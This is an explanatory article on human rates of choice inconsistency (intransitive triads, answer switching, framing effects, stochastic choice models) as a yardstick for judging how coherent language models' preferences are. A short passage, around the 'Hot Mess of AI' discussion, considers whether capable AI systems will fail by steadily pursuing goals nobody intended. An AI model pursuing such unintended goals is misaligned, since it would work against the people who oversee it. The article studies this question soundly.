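# Human rates of choice inconsistency as a yardstick for AI coherence

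## Choice inconsistency and the case for a human comparison

Choice inconsistency is any pattern of choices that one fixed ranking of the options, applied without error, could not produce. Economists and psychologists have measured it in people for more than half a century, mostly by asking volunteers to choose between two options many times. In the past few years, researchers have asked the same kind of question of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and have drawn conclusions about whether the models have values and how they might go wrong. Those conclusions are hard to assess without knowing how people do on comparable tests.

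Suppose Nora is planning a week's holiday, and on Monday a friend asks her to choose between destinations two at a time. She picks the coast over the mountains, the mountains over the city, and the city over the coast. On Thursday the friend repeats the question about the coast and the mountains word for word, and this time she picks the mountains. He then asks again about the mountains and the city, but describes the mountains as wet on three days in ten, whereas on Monday he had described them as dry on seven days in ten. This time she picks the city.

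In this field, a preference means favouring one option over another, and researchers usually infer it from what the person picks. A ranking lists the options from best to worst, so it determines which option is preferred in any pair. No ranking fits Nora's choices on Monday, because she turned down every destination once, and she would never have turned down the top option in a ranking she was following. Her choices violate transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Three options chosen in a circle like this are called a cyclic triad.

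The coast-or-mountains example is simpler because the question on Thursday was identical and the answer changed. The switching rate is the share of identical choice problems that a chooser answers differently on two occasions.

The weather question concerns description invariance, the requirement that rewording a problem without changing its content should not change the choice. Seven dry days in ten and three wet days in ten are the same weather. If the rewording changes the answer, that change is a framing effect. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, described such effects as contrary to what they called the invariance criterion of rational choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, made the more general claim that different descriptions of the same decision problem often produce different preferences.

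These categories overlap. If Nora had given Thursday's answer about the coast and the mountains on Monday, her Monday choices would have fitted a ranking (mountains, city, coast), so one wavering answer was enough to create the circle. Her change of mind about the city might also have had nothing to do with the wording, since she changed another answer when the wording stayed the same. To establish a framing effect, a researcher has to show that answers change more often after rewording than after repetition.

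Some circular choices result from following a consistent rule. Sleboda and Sokolowska (2017), in *Measurements of Rationality*, retell Amos Tversky's example of an employer comparing three job candidates, X, Y and Z. The employer cares most about intelligence and considers experience only when the difference in intelligence is too small to notice. X is the most experienced and Z the most intelligent, with Y between them on both counts. The differences in intelligence between X and Y and between Y and Z are too small to notice, so the employer goes by experience and prefers X to Y and Y to Z. The difference between X and Z is large enough to notice, so the employer prefers Z to X. An employer who applied this rule without error would make the same circular choices every time.

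Detecting two further kinds of inconsistency takes more than repeated two-way choices. Nora shows a preference reversal if she picks the coast over the city but would pay more for the week in the city. Menu dependence is a change in the relative preference for two options when a third is added or removed. Nora shows it if she leans towards the mountains over the coast, but leans towards the coast once the friend adds a second, shabbier seaside resort to the list.

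### Three coin flips

To work out how many circles someone with no preferences would produce, suppose Nora flips a fair coin to answer each of the three Monday questions. Each question has two possible answers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely patterns.

| Coast or mountains? | Mountains or city? | City or coast? | Ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| coast | mountains | coast | coast, mountains, city |
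| coast | city | coast | coast, city, mountains |
| coast | city | city | city, coast, mountains |
| mountains | city | city | city, mountains, coast |
| mountains | mountains | city | mountains, city, coast |
| mountains | mountains | coast | mountains, coast, city |
| coast | mountains | city | none |
| mountains | city | coast | none |

Choosing between each pair of three options can produce eight patterns. Six match the six possible rankings of the options, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. Coin flips therefore produce a cyclic triad 25% of the time.

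That figure holds for any three options drawn from a longer list, if the chooser flips a coin for every pair. In a sense it also covers longer circles, because any circle of four or more options contains a circle of three. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) explains that this is why the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith took the triad as their basic unit. They counted the cyclic triads in a complete set of pairwise choices, divided by the largest number possible for that many options, and subtracted the result from 1, so a score of 1 means there are no circles.

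The largest possible share of circular triads shrinks as the number of options grows. With an odd number of options, n, at most (n³ − n)/24 triads can be circular. That is 100% of triads with three options, 50% (5 of 10) with five, and just under 26% with 101, which is barely more than coin flips produce on average. A coin-flipper's average consistency score is therefore 3/(n + 1), or 0.75 with three options, 0.5 with five, and about 0.03 with 101. A score of 0.5 could be respectable or pure noise, depending on the number of options.

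The 25% figure also depends on the response format. If an "equally good" button is added, there are 27 possible patterns of answers for three options, and 14 of them are intransitive, so someone pressing the three buttons at random would break transitivity 52% of the time.

### One number, three standards

An inconsistency rate can be judged against perfect consistency, chance, or the human rate. The choice of standard often affects the judgment more than the rate itself does.

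In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, Tyumeneva and Vergeles (2021) gave 250 university students pairs of reasons for studying, such as interest in the subject, getting a diploma or meeting friends, and asked which mattered more to them. They checked 27 triads per student and found that, on average, 5% were intransitive. That falls short of perfect consistency but is a fifth of the rate that random choices would produce. For a human comparison, they used an earlier experiment in which people comparing others on plain quantities such as height and weight violated transitivity about 4% of the time. By that standard, the students were about as consistent as people are when a true order certainly exists.

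The standard of perfect consistency comes from theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the logic of preference usually deals with the preferences of rational individuals, while psychologists study the preferences that people's behaviour reveals. The theoretical standard is appealing because meeting it has an exact meaning. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) builds on representation theorems, which show that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective could have produced them. So a chooser whose choices satisfy all the axioms is, for those choices, indistinguishable from one pursuing an objective.

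The objective behind consistent choices could be terrible, as Andrews says bluntly. It could also be trivial, since someone who always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet never makes circular choices. The standard is also strict, because a chooser who slips once in a thousand choices fails it along with someone who flips a coin. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested models on 12 sets of moral vignettes, and no model's choices satisfied a transitivity condition in all 12, although most of the models' behaviour across those sets did fit a single rank order.

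Comparing a chooser's inconsistency rate with chance only tests whether the choices carry any information about preferences. Beating chance is usually easy, and a chooser can beat it by a wide margin while still being too erratic to rely on. A rate near 25% doesn't prove that the chooser was guessing, either. Someone who always takes the option on the left, with the sides assigned at random, will also choose in a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) about a quarter of the time.

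The human standard shows what ordinary choosers manage, but there is no single human rate of inconsistency. A human baseline is always a rate, or a spread of rates, for a stated task, sample and procedure. In the motives study, about 60% of the students had no intransitive triads and the highest individual rate was 44%, so the 5% average describes few of them. Rates also vary by task. In a follow-up, *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, 8% of triads about motives were intransitive, compared with 2.6% for age, height and weight. The paper calls the 8% "not quite large" based on that comparison, though it is also about three times the rate for plain quantities.

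Inconsistency also depends on the options, because people and models mostly make circular choices among things they rank close together. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) shows that, for options spaced evenly along a scale, the expected number of circles grows in proportion to the length of the list, while the number of triads grows with its cube. Most of the added triads contain an option so much better or worse than the others that a circle is very unlikely. The same erratic chooser can therefore look more consistent on a longer list.

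*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that includes all three standards. In each of 25 rounds, a model split 100 points between two accounts and was told that a random draw would decide which account paid out. The rate at which points turned into money varied from round to round. The choices were scored on the critical cost efficiency index, which is roughly the largest fraction to which every budget can be shrunk so that the choices stop contradicting one another. A score of 1 means no shrinking is needed. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1.000, and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 0.953. Simulated agents choosing at random scored significantly below every model. Average scores for people in comparable experiments ranged from 0.881 to 0.980.

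Llama's score of 0.953 is above chance but short of a perfect score, and it is well within the range of human averages. Yet when Wang and colleagues compared Llama directly with the people in one earlier experiment, Llama did significantly worse. The results differ because the researchers used two different human standards.

Descriptions of results can hide all this. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had language models judge which of two long answers to a question was better. GPT-4o's judgements ran in a circle 4.7% of the time, which the paper describes as "strong internal consistency", while it treats Gemini-2.5's 15.3% as inconsistency. Both rates are well below 25%, and neither is zero. GPT-4o's rate is also almost exactly that of the students weighing their reasons for going to university, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o is as coherent as a student, because comparing long answers is a different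 task.

### What hangs on the word "coherent"

Coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit together as if they came from one set of preferences. The term means little without a specified test. Two quite different arguments about AI systems depend heavily on the concept of coherence.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) call preferences coherent when they are complete (the chooser can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). They found that larger models came closer to this ideal, with the largest violating transitivity in under 1% of sampled triads, and concluded that value systems had emerged in models in a meaningful sense. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) retested this by making the outcomes that models chose between gradually better or worse, and found current models less coherent than the earlier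 work had suggested.

A model may be less coherent than earlier work suggested without being less coherent than people, so a human baseline is useful. Nobody doubts that the students in the motives study had motives, even though some of their choices were circular. If a 5% rate doesn't rule out motives in the students, a similar rate on a matched test cannot by itself rule them out in a model. A low rate removes one objection to attributing values to a model, but it doesn't establish that the model has any, because a model with no circular choices might be doing the equivalent of choosing alphabetically.

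The other argument forecasts how AI systems will fail. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether very capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing a goal nobody intended or by acting as a "hot mess", with no goal at all. They split a model's error into bias, which is its consistent deviation from the right answer, and variance, which is how much its answers differ between attempts. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". In the 2025 models they tested, error-incoherence rose the longer a model reasoned. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

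Error-incoherence is different from anything measured in Nora's week. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an error-incoherence of zero. The measure also needs a right answer, and there is none when choosing between coast and mountains. A count of cyclic triads therefore cannot be used in the forecast as a substitute for error-incoherence. People who waver over small choices still finish degrees and carry out long frauds, so a modest rate of inconsistency on a questionnaire is weak evidence that a chooser cannot pursue a goal.

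It is easy to forget how people behave when judging a machine. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhumans against an inflated view of human competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise counts it as a bias to hold models to standards that humans would not meet.

Measuring human rates is the obvious remedy, but people and models must be tested under comparable conditions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a study in which people outperformed language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. Unlike the models, the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

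### Describing and judging

Millière and Rathkopf say that whether humans are the right yardstick for language models depends on how one uses the yardstick. For choice inconsistency, the yardstick has two main uses, which need different evidence.

The descriptive use compares how often a model and people switch their choices or show cyclic preferences. This comparison is empirical and implies no praise or blame. It requires matched tasks and conditions and a specified human sample.

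The normative use judges whether a model is good enough, which depends on what the model is for. Suppose a hospital tests software that ranks patients for surgery and finds that it switches exactly as often as the surgeons do. That settles the descriptive question, but the hospital may still reject the software on the grounds that a patient's place in the queue should not depend on the day of the week, and that the surgeons' own switching was the reason for wanting software. A film recommender that switched twice as often as its users might trouble nobody. Perfect consistency would not settle the hospital's decision either, since software that always put the richest patient first would never produce a circle.

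## How often people change their answer to the same question

Researchers measure how often people change their answers by asking them the same question twice, some time apart. Someone who chooses between two options by flipping a coin will switch 50% of the time, because the second flip is as likely to differ from the first as to match it. A switching rate of 25% is therefore already half of what guessing would produce.

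Most of the evidence concerns choices between gambles, which an experimenter can describe and repeat exactly, and pay out on. The finding that people change their choices when offered the same gambles again dates back to a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, according to Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*.

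### Gambles on a questionnaire

Camerer (1989), in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, gave business students a questionnaire with 13 pairs of gambles, one pair to a page. One pair appeared twice. Of 348 students, 31.6% chose the other gamble the second time. Camerer called this "distressingly close" to 50% but comparable with other results, citing a rate of 26.5% from a working paper by Starmer and Sugden. Students who played one of their gambles for real money switched about as often as those who did not.

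The choices were unusually close. In two of the three sets of gambles, both options in a pair had the same expected value, which is the average payout over many plays. The students also could not say that they liked two gambles equally. Some of the switching probably came from students who had no preference and picked at random.

Even within one short questionnaire, students switched more often when more pairs came between the original question and its repeat. When the repeat came immediately after the original, 4 of 30 students switched (13%), though with so few students the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. Camerer's figures imply that 23 of 82 switched (28%) when one to three other pairs came between, and 83 of 236 (35%) when four or more did. Camerer suspected that memory was responsible. If so, the 13% partly reflects how well students remembered their last answer, and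 is a weaker measure of how settled their preferences were.

Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, tested whether this kind of noise fades with experience. He gave people the same set of gambles five times, in a new random order each time. They changed 10.2% of their choices from one round to the next, about a third of Camerer's rate. The noise faded for some people but not for others. Few researchers had looked at this, because most experiments repeated a question only once. These included Hey's earlier work with Orme (1994) and Ballinger and Wilcox's *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity* (1997), which mainly tested models of choice error.

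### The same gambles, round after round

Spicer and colleagues wanted to know whether question order caused some of the switching in older experiments. A gamble may look better after a run of poor ones than after a run of good ones, so people might change their answers if the experimenter shuffles the questions between rounds.

The researchers recruited 166 people, who chose one gamble from each of 50 pairs and repeated the full set four times in a single session. In half the pairs the possible results were winning £1, £3 or £5, and in the other half they were losing £1, winning £1 or winning £3. Participants received £4 plus the result of one gamble they had chosen, which the computer picked at random at the end. They saw no results while they were choosing. In three of the pairs one gamble was plainly better than the other, and the researchers dropped 11 people who chose it fewer than 10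 times out of 12. The analysis covered the remaining 155 people and 47 pairs.

Four answers to the same question form six pairs. Across all six, people gave the same answer 80.7% of the time and switched 19.3% of the time. That switching rate is nearly twice the rate Hey found with a larger version of the same set of gambles.

The two rates differ partly because Hey compared only neighbouring rounds, whereas Spicer and colleagues also compared rounds further apart. Each extra round of separation cut the odds of a person giving the same answer by about 16%. By a rough calculation, this accounts for only about two of the nine percentage points between the studies. Hey also drew the probabilities as slices of a circle, while Spicer and colleagues printed them as fractions, but nobody has shown that this explains the rest.

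The order of the questions did not affect how consistently people answered. Each participant saw two orders in alternation, so the first round matched the third and the second matched the fourth. Agreement was no higher between matching rounds. However, matching rounds were always two rounds apart, and the longer gap could have hidden a benefit from the matching order. Spicer and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which matching rounds were sometimes next to each other and sometimes further apart. They analysed data from 28 people, who answered 72 new pairs of gambles 12 times each over three days in one week. Order again made no difference, and the data favoured "no effect" over an effect by about 200 to 1.

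Agreement in the second experiment averaged 76.0%, a switching rate of 24.0%. Spicer and colleagues think agreement was lower than in the first experiment because more of the comparisons were between distant rounds. Glöckner and Pachur had earlier found 79% agreement when they repeated some of the same gambles once.

In both experiments, people became more consistent as they went on. In the first, they were also more consistent when the two gambles had very different expected values. The evidence for this was mixed in the second, where a conventional test found a small effect but a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect.

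People became more consistent without getting better at choosing between gambles, at least by the usual measure of expected value. In the first experiment, people chose the gamble with the higher expected value less often as the rounds went by, and 88% of individuals moved in that direction. In the second experiment, there was no reliable change. People's choices also did not move reliably closer to maximising expected utility, which replaces the pounds in the calculation with how much each amount is worth to the person choosing.

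The use of simple, cautious rules did increase. In one pair from the first experiment, for example, the first gamble offered a 5/8 chance of £5 and a 3/8 chance of £1, and the second a 7/8 chance of £3 and a 1/8 chance of £5. The first is worth £3.50 on average and the second £3.25. But the second always pays at least £3, so someone who avoids the gamble with the lowest possible payout will choose it every time. A participant who wavered early on and then settled on this rule would become completely consistent on this pair, but would give up an average of 25p per choice.

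Spicer and colleagues could not tell whether people adopted such rules because they had learned what they wanted or because they were tired, so a falling switching rate is not evidence of better choices. If a model answers more consistently than its predecessor, that is not evidence of better choices either.

### Moral dilemmas a week apart

Most of what people ask AI systems is very different from gambles for a few pounds. Moral questions are closer. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, somebody can save five people by causing the death of one. In one case, a visitor to a chemical plant can divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. In another, a surgeon can kill a patient during routine surgery and use the organs to save five others. An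 earlier thesis, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), contains the full wording.

Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "Neither". The researchers changed the characters' names the second time so that people would be less likely to recognise the stories.

Although 49% of ratings changed, only 14% crossed the midpoint, which corresponds to switching between "should" and "should not". Someone who moves from 2 to 3, for example, still thinks the character should act. About another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. Leaving those out, people who took a side both times changed sides at least 16% of the time. A forced choice between two answers would probably have produced more switches, because people at the midpoint would have had to pick a side.

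When people changed sides, they usually moved a substantial distance, averaging 3.6 points out of a possible six. The changes were spread across many participants, with 54% changing sides on at least one dilemma and only about 5% on three or more. The rate of changing sides ranged from 8% for the surgeon dilemma to 20% for the gas dilemma.

It is unlikely that most of these changes came from people thinking about the dilemmas during the week and finding good reasons to change their minds. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked again after another week, when 241 people gave usable answers. This time 43% of ratings changed and 12% crossed the midpoint. If reasons had persuaded people the first time, most should have kept their new answers, but those who had changed once were more likely than others to change again. Someone who keeps thinking about a finely balanced dilemma could be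 persuaded twice, so the repeated changes are not decisive alone. But only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

These dilemmas are outlandish and deliberately hard, but people's answers to them were about as stable as their answers to the more ordinary statements on two standard morality questionnaires. Rehren had expected the dilemma answers to be less stable. The result makes it harder to dismiss the switching as a product of strange scenarios like runaway trolleys, though people might be steadier if real lives depended on their answers.

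### Who should get the kidney?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Researchers collect such judgments, usually only once, to build AI tools that reflect people's moral views. In the larger of the two studies, the analysis covered 52 people, who answered 60 questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the position of the patients and the order of their details to make the repeats hard to spot.

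Three of the repeated questions were easy. In one, Patient A would gain 20 years of life and Patient B only five. A had also waited longer, had a healthier weight and had two elderly dependants, while B had none. B's only advantage was being able to work more hours after the operation. About 99% of answers favoured A. The other three questions were hard. In one, A would gain 25 years and B 20, and A had more dependants, but B had waited two years longer and would be able to work 30 hours a week, compared with ten for A. For this question, 63% of answers favoured A.

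Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched the patient they chose more often. On this measure people were at least 99% stable on the easy questions and 86% to 88% stable on the hard ones. The remaining 12% to 14% on the hard questions understates the switching rate, which is how often two answers from the same person differ. For example, someone who chooses Patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable. Their ten answers can be paired in 45 ways, and 16 of those pairs contain one answer for A and one for B, so their switching rate is 16/45, or 36%.

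If someone is asked a question *n* times and gives their more common answer a share *s* of the time, their switching rate is 2*s*(1 − *s*) × *n*/(*n* − 1). Averaging this over a group requires both the mean of *s* and how much it varies from person to person. Boerstler and colleagues published both, and their figures imply switching rates of roughly 18% to 23% on the hard questions and 1% to 2% on the easy ones. The rates on the hard questions are therefore similar to those for Spicer's gambles.

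Several obvious explanations for the switching fail. Slips of the finger are unlikely, because people had to confirm each choice in a window and went back less than 2% of the time. Haste is also an unlikely cause, because people took longer when they departed from their usual choice (an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one hard question). Having too much to compare is not the whole explanation, because the patients differed on all five details in both the easy question described above and the hard ones.

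On the hard questions, the closer the two patients were by a person's own priorities, the less stable that person's answers were. Boerstler and colleagues estimated these priorities by using each person's answers to work out how much weight they gave to each detail, then scored the patients with those weights. Stability also varied a lot from person to person. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six questions, while others split their answers evenly on some hard questions.

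People may have applied different standards on different days. To check, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Models of two sessions from the same person agreed on 80% of possible questions, compared with 73% for two different people. Because the models are imperfect, they would have agreed on only 89% even for a hypothetical participant who followed one fixed rule without error. The gap between 80% and 89% is consistent with shifting standards, but random wavering around fixed standards would also produce a gap.

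Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people, who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. They report that people changed their response 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, again measured as the share of answers that departed from the person's usual choice. The switching rate can't be calculated exactly without knowing how this share varied between people, but it can't be lower than the share itself. For the hardest question, it was therefore at least 20% and could have been as high as 38%. The people in the analysis may also have been more consistent than most, because they were the ones who kept returning. Fewer than a third of the 1,410 participants gave valid answers in three or more sessions.

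In the larger study, too, people changed their answers more often on difficult questions, meaning those that were close by their own standards. They also did so more often when they took more of the patients' details into account. Some of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer details as the sessions went on, which resembles the drift towards simple rules among Spicer's gamblers. In both cases the cause could be fatigue or people working out what they care about, and their choices alone don't show which. Keswani and colleagues point out that the difference matters to anyone training a system on such answers, because the system should follow a considered change of view but ignore the effects of tiredness.

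In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants changed their minds about what should count while they were explaining themselves. Two reconsidered whether a patient's dependants were relevant when the interviewer asked for their reasons. So some changes of answer do come from reasoning, even if it explains few of the changes in the dilemma study.

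### Why there is no single human rate

The table puts these results on one scale. The kidney figures are conversions from published stability scores.

| Study | Questions | Time between askings | Switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer | One pair of gambles, repeated once | Within one questionnaire | 32% |
| Hey | Gambles, five rounds | From one round to the next | 10% |
| Spicer and colleagues, first experiment | 47 pairs of gambles, four rounds | Within one session | 19% |
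| Spicer and colleagues, second experiment | 72 pairs of gambles, 12 rounds | Up to a week | 24% |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Six moral dilemmas, three times | 6 to 8 days | 14%, then 12% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, easy questions | Three kidney choices | Up to two weeks | 1% to 2% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, hard questions | Three kidney choices | Up to two weeks | 18% to 23% |
| Keswani and colleagues, hardest question | One kidney choice | Up to two weeks | At least 20% |

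The rate of switching depends most on how close the options are. The clearest evidence comes from the kidney studies, in which the same people answered easy and hard questions in the same sessions and switched at least nine times as often on the hard ones. An experimenter can therefore get almost any rate by choosing the questions. Camerer's high figure came from gambles that were mostly matched in expected value, and the lowest figures came from questions on which nearly everyone agreed.

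Delay matters too, but less. In Camerer's questionnaire and both of Spicer's experiments, people agreed with their earlier answers less often when the gap between askings was longer. Yet people changed sides on moral dilemmas less often after a week than business students changed gambles within one questionnaire, so the length of the gap is a poor guide to consistency unless the questions are the same. Practice has the opposite effect to delay. Spicer's participants agreed with themselves more in later rounds, and people in the dilemma study changed sides slightly less often over the second interval than over the first, although some had left by then.

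It is therefore risky to hold a model to a single figure such as "people contradict themselves a quarter of the time". A model that switches its answer on 10% of repeated questions would look more consistent than Camerer's students but less consistent than people answering the easy kidney questions. A fair comparison has to match the questions, the delay between repeats and the amount of practice.

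## Separating random variation from conflicting preferences

Nora chose the coast over the mountains on Monday but reversed her choice on Thursday. She may have made a mistake, or her preference may have changed. Her answers alone don't show which. Distinguishing mistakes from changes of preference requires a stochastic choice model, which gives the probability of each choice instead of predicting a single one. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, points out that these models are themselves hypotheses, which researchers can often test. Different models rule out different patterns of answers, so the evidence needed to show that Nora's preferences conflict depends on the model.

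### A fixed chance of error

In the simplest model, which the economists David Harless and Colin Camerer used in 1994, the chooser has one fixed ranking and picks the wrong option with the same probability, *e*, on every question. If Nora prefers the coast to the mountains, then

P(coast over mountains) = 1 − *e*

where *e* is her error rate. Lapses of attention could produce errors like this. If Nora stops paying attention on 10% of questions and picks at random, she will still be right on half of them, so her error rate is 5%.

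The error rate has to be below 50%, because otherwise there would be no reason to say that Nora prefers the coast. She should therefore pick the higher-ranked option most of the time in every pair. Her choices should then satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which means that if someone chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time. If Nora answered each of her three questions 100 times, and picked the coast over the mountains, the mountains over the city and the city over the coast 80 times each, errors around a single ranking could not plausibly explain her choices.

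Contrary to this model, people do not make errors at a constant rate. In the kidney studies, the same people switched far more often on hard questions than on easy ones. *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk* (Butler, Isoni and Loomes, 2012) calls a constant error rate inadequate in most circumstances.

### Errors that shrink as the gap grows

A more realistic model takes its name from Gustav Fechner, who studied how well people perceive physical differences in the nineteenth century. Hey and Orme applied it to gambles in 1994. Each option has a value, V, to the chooser, and the chance of picking A over B depends on the gap:

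P(A over B) = F(λ[V(A) − V(B)])

F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two options have the same value. λ measures the chooser's precision, so a larger λ means fewer errors for the same gap in value. The curve is often the logistic, F(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If the coast is worth 2 to Nora, the mountains 1 and the city 0, and λ is 1, she picks the coast over the mountains 73% of the time, the mountains over the city 73% of the time, and the coast over the city 88% of the time.

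The last figure is the highest because the gap between the coast and the city is the sum of the other two gaps. Fechner's model always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if someone chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. If the first two rates were both 80% and the rate for A over C were 60%, the choices would satisfy the weak condition but break the strong one.

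People break the strong condition. Wilcox, in *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, describes the evidence against it as common and longstanding, and says that a moderate version generally fits better. In that version, the rate at which A beats C is at least the smaller of the other two rates. These violations are weak evidence of conflicting preferences, because varying noise is a simpler explanation. Similar options are easier to compare than dissimilar ones, so the amount of noise can vary from pair to pair even when the ranking is fixed.

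Butler and colleagues' own experiment supports that explanation. They asked 138 students to compare each of two bets with the same sets of alternatives. The safer bet offered a 90% or 65% chance of £10, and the riskier bet offered a 25% chance of £40. They inferred how noisy each bet was from how gradually students switched away from it as the alternative improved. The riskier bet appeared noisier when the alternatives were sure sums of money, but the safer bet appeared noisier when the alternatives were bets with an even smaller chance of winning £60. The basic Fechner model cannot explain both results, because it assumes that each bet carries a fixed amount of noise.

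The model also predicts more obvious mistakes than people make. A sure 103 points is worth only slightly more than a sure 98, so the model implies that someone who chooses inconsistently between close gambles should often take the 98. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) found that only 4 of 103 people chose inconsistently when they faced this choice four times. People seem to notice when one option is plainly better and choose it without weighing the two.

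### A different ranking each time

Perhaps Nora makes no errors but wants different things at different moments. The psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested in 1927 that the value of an option fluctuates, and that people choose whichever option they value most at the time. The best-known version of his model leads to the same formula as Fechner's, and many economists call both "random utility". In the version that the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed for gambles, the chooser in effect draws one of several rankings at random and follows it without error.

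Suppose Nora's urn contains three equally likely rankings:

- coast, mountains, city
- mountains, city, coast
- city, coast, mountains

The coast ranks above the mountains in two of the three rankings, the mountains rank above the city in two, and the city ranks above the coast in two. If Nora draws a ranking for each question, she will choose the coast over the mountains two-thirds of the time, and will choose the mountains over the city and the city over the coast equally often. Her majority choices form a cycle and violate weak stochastic transitivity, although every ranking in the urn is transitive. Wilcox notes that this is the voting paradox, in which a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even though no individual voter does.

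Random utility does rule out some patterns of choice. Any ranking agrees with at least one and at most two of the three steps in a circle, so the probabilities of the three steps must add up to between 1 and 2. Some mixture of rankings could produce rates of 60% for each step, which add up to 1.8, but no mixture could produce the patient Nora's rates of 80%, which add up to 2.4.

The random utility model handles plainly worse options better than Fechner's model does, since every sensible ranking puts more money above less, but it does worse on some other choices. Wilcox looked at 16 pairs of gambles from Hey's experiment in which both gambles had the same average payout but one had more widely spread payouts. If people maximise expected utility and each randomly drawn preference is either cautious or adventurous throughout, they should take the safer gamble equally often in all 16 pairs.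 Instead, they generally took it more often when the gap in value was larger, as Fechner's model predicts. Random utility models can avoid this problem by dropping the assumption that people maximise expected utility.

The chance of a circle also depends on how often Nora draws a ranking. If she draws a new one for every question, the chance is (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or one in three. That is higher than with coin flips, and it is the highest that any mixture of transitive rankings can produce with a new draw for each question. If she draws one ranking each morning and keeps it all day, she will never choose in a circle within a day. In both cases, her answer to any one question will change between Monday and Thursday 44% of the time. A researcher can therefore infer little about circles from a switching rate measured across days without also knowing how long a preference lasts.

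### Telling error from preference with repeats

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum's true-and-error model separates random variation from conflicting preferences by asking each question at least twice in the same session. It assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed within a session but may differ between sessions, and that errors occur independently.

Let *p* be the probability that Nora truly prefers the coast to the mountains in a given session, and *e* her error rate on that question. If she answers it twice, then

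P(coast both times) = *p*(1 − *e*)² + (1 − *p*)*e*²

P(mountains both times) = *pe*² + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)²

P(one of each) = 2*e*(1 − *e*)

The last formula does not contain *p*, so disagreements within a session show the error rate, whatever Nora prefers and however often she changes her mind between sessions. The other two formulas then give *p*. The same method works for a group, with *p* as the share of people who prefer the coast.

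This model does not assume that preferences are transitive, and it lets each question have its own error rate, which avoids the main weakness of Harless and Camerer's model. If the session includes all three holiday questions, researchers can estimate how often Nora has a genuinely circular preference, just as they estimate how often she has any particular ranking.

The model assumes that each person makes independent errors around a fixed preference, which may not be true. If preferences drift during a session, the model will count some of the drift as error. Many of Spicer's gamblers seem to have wavered and then settled on a cautious rule, which doesn't fit the assumption either. Under the model, "coast, then mountains" is exactly as likely as "mountains, then coast", so more switches in one direction than the other would be a warning sign.

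### From switching to circles

These models make it possible to work out how many circles to expect from error alone. Suppose Nora always ranks the coast first, the mountains second and the city third, and that she makes errors independently and at the same rate on all three questions. She switches when exactly one of her two answers to a question is wrong, so her switching rate is 2*e*(1 − *e*). Suppose that rate is 20%, which is close to the figures for gambles and hard kidney questions. Then *e*(1 − *e*) is 0.1, and

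*e* = (1 − √0.6)/2 ≈ 0.113

She picks the option she does not prefer about 11% of the time.

Errors can lead her into a circle in two ways:

- She gets both neighbouring pairs right but wrongly picks the city over the coast. The probability is (1 − *e*)²*e*.
- She gets both neighbouring pairs wrong but correctly picks the coast over the city. The probability is *e*²(1 − *e*).

The two probabilities add up to *e*(1 − *e*), or 10%, so someone with a transitive ranking would choose in a circle one time in ten. On these assumptions, the rate of circles is always half the switching rate, even for coin flips, where the two rates are 25% and 50%.

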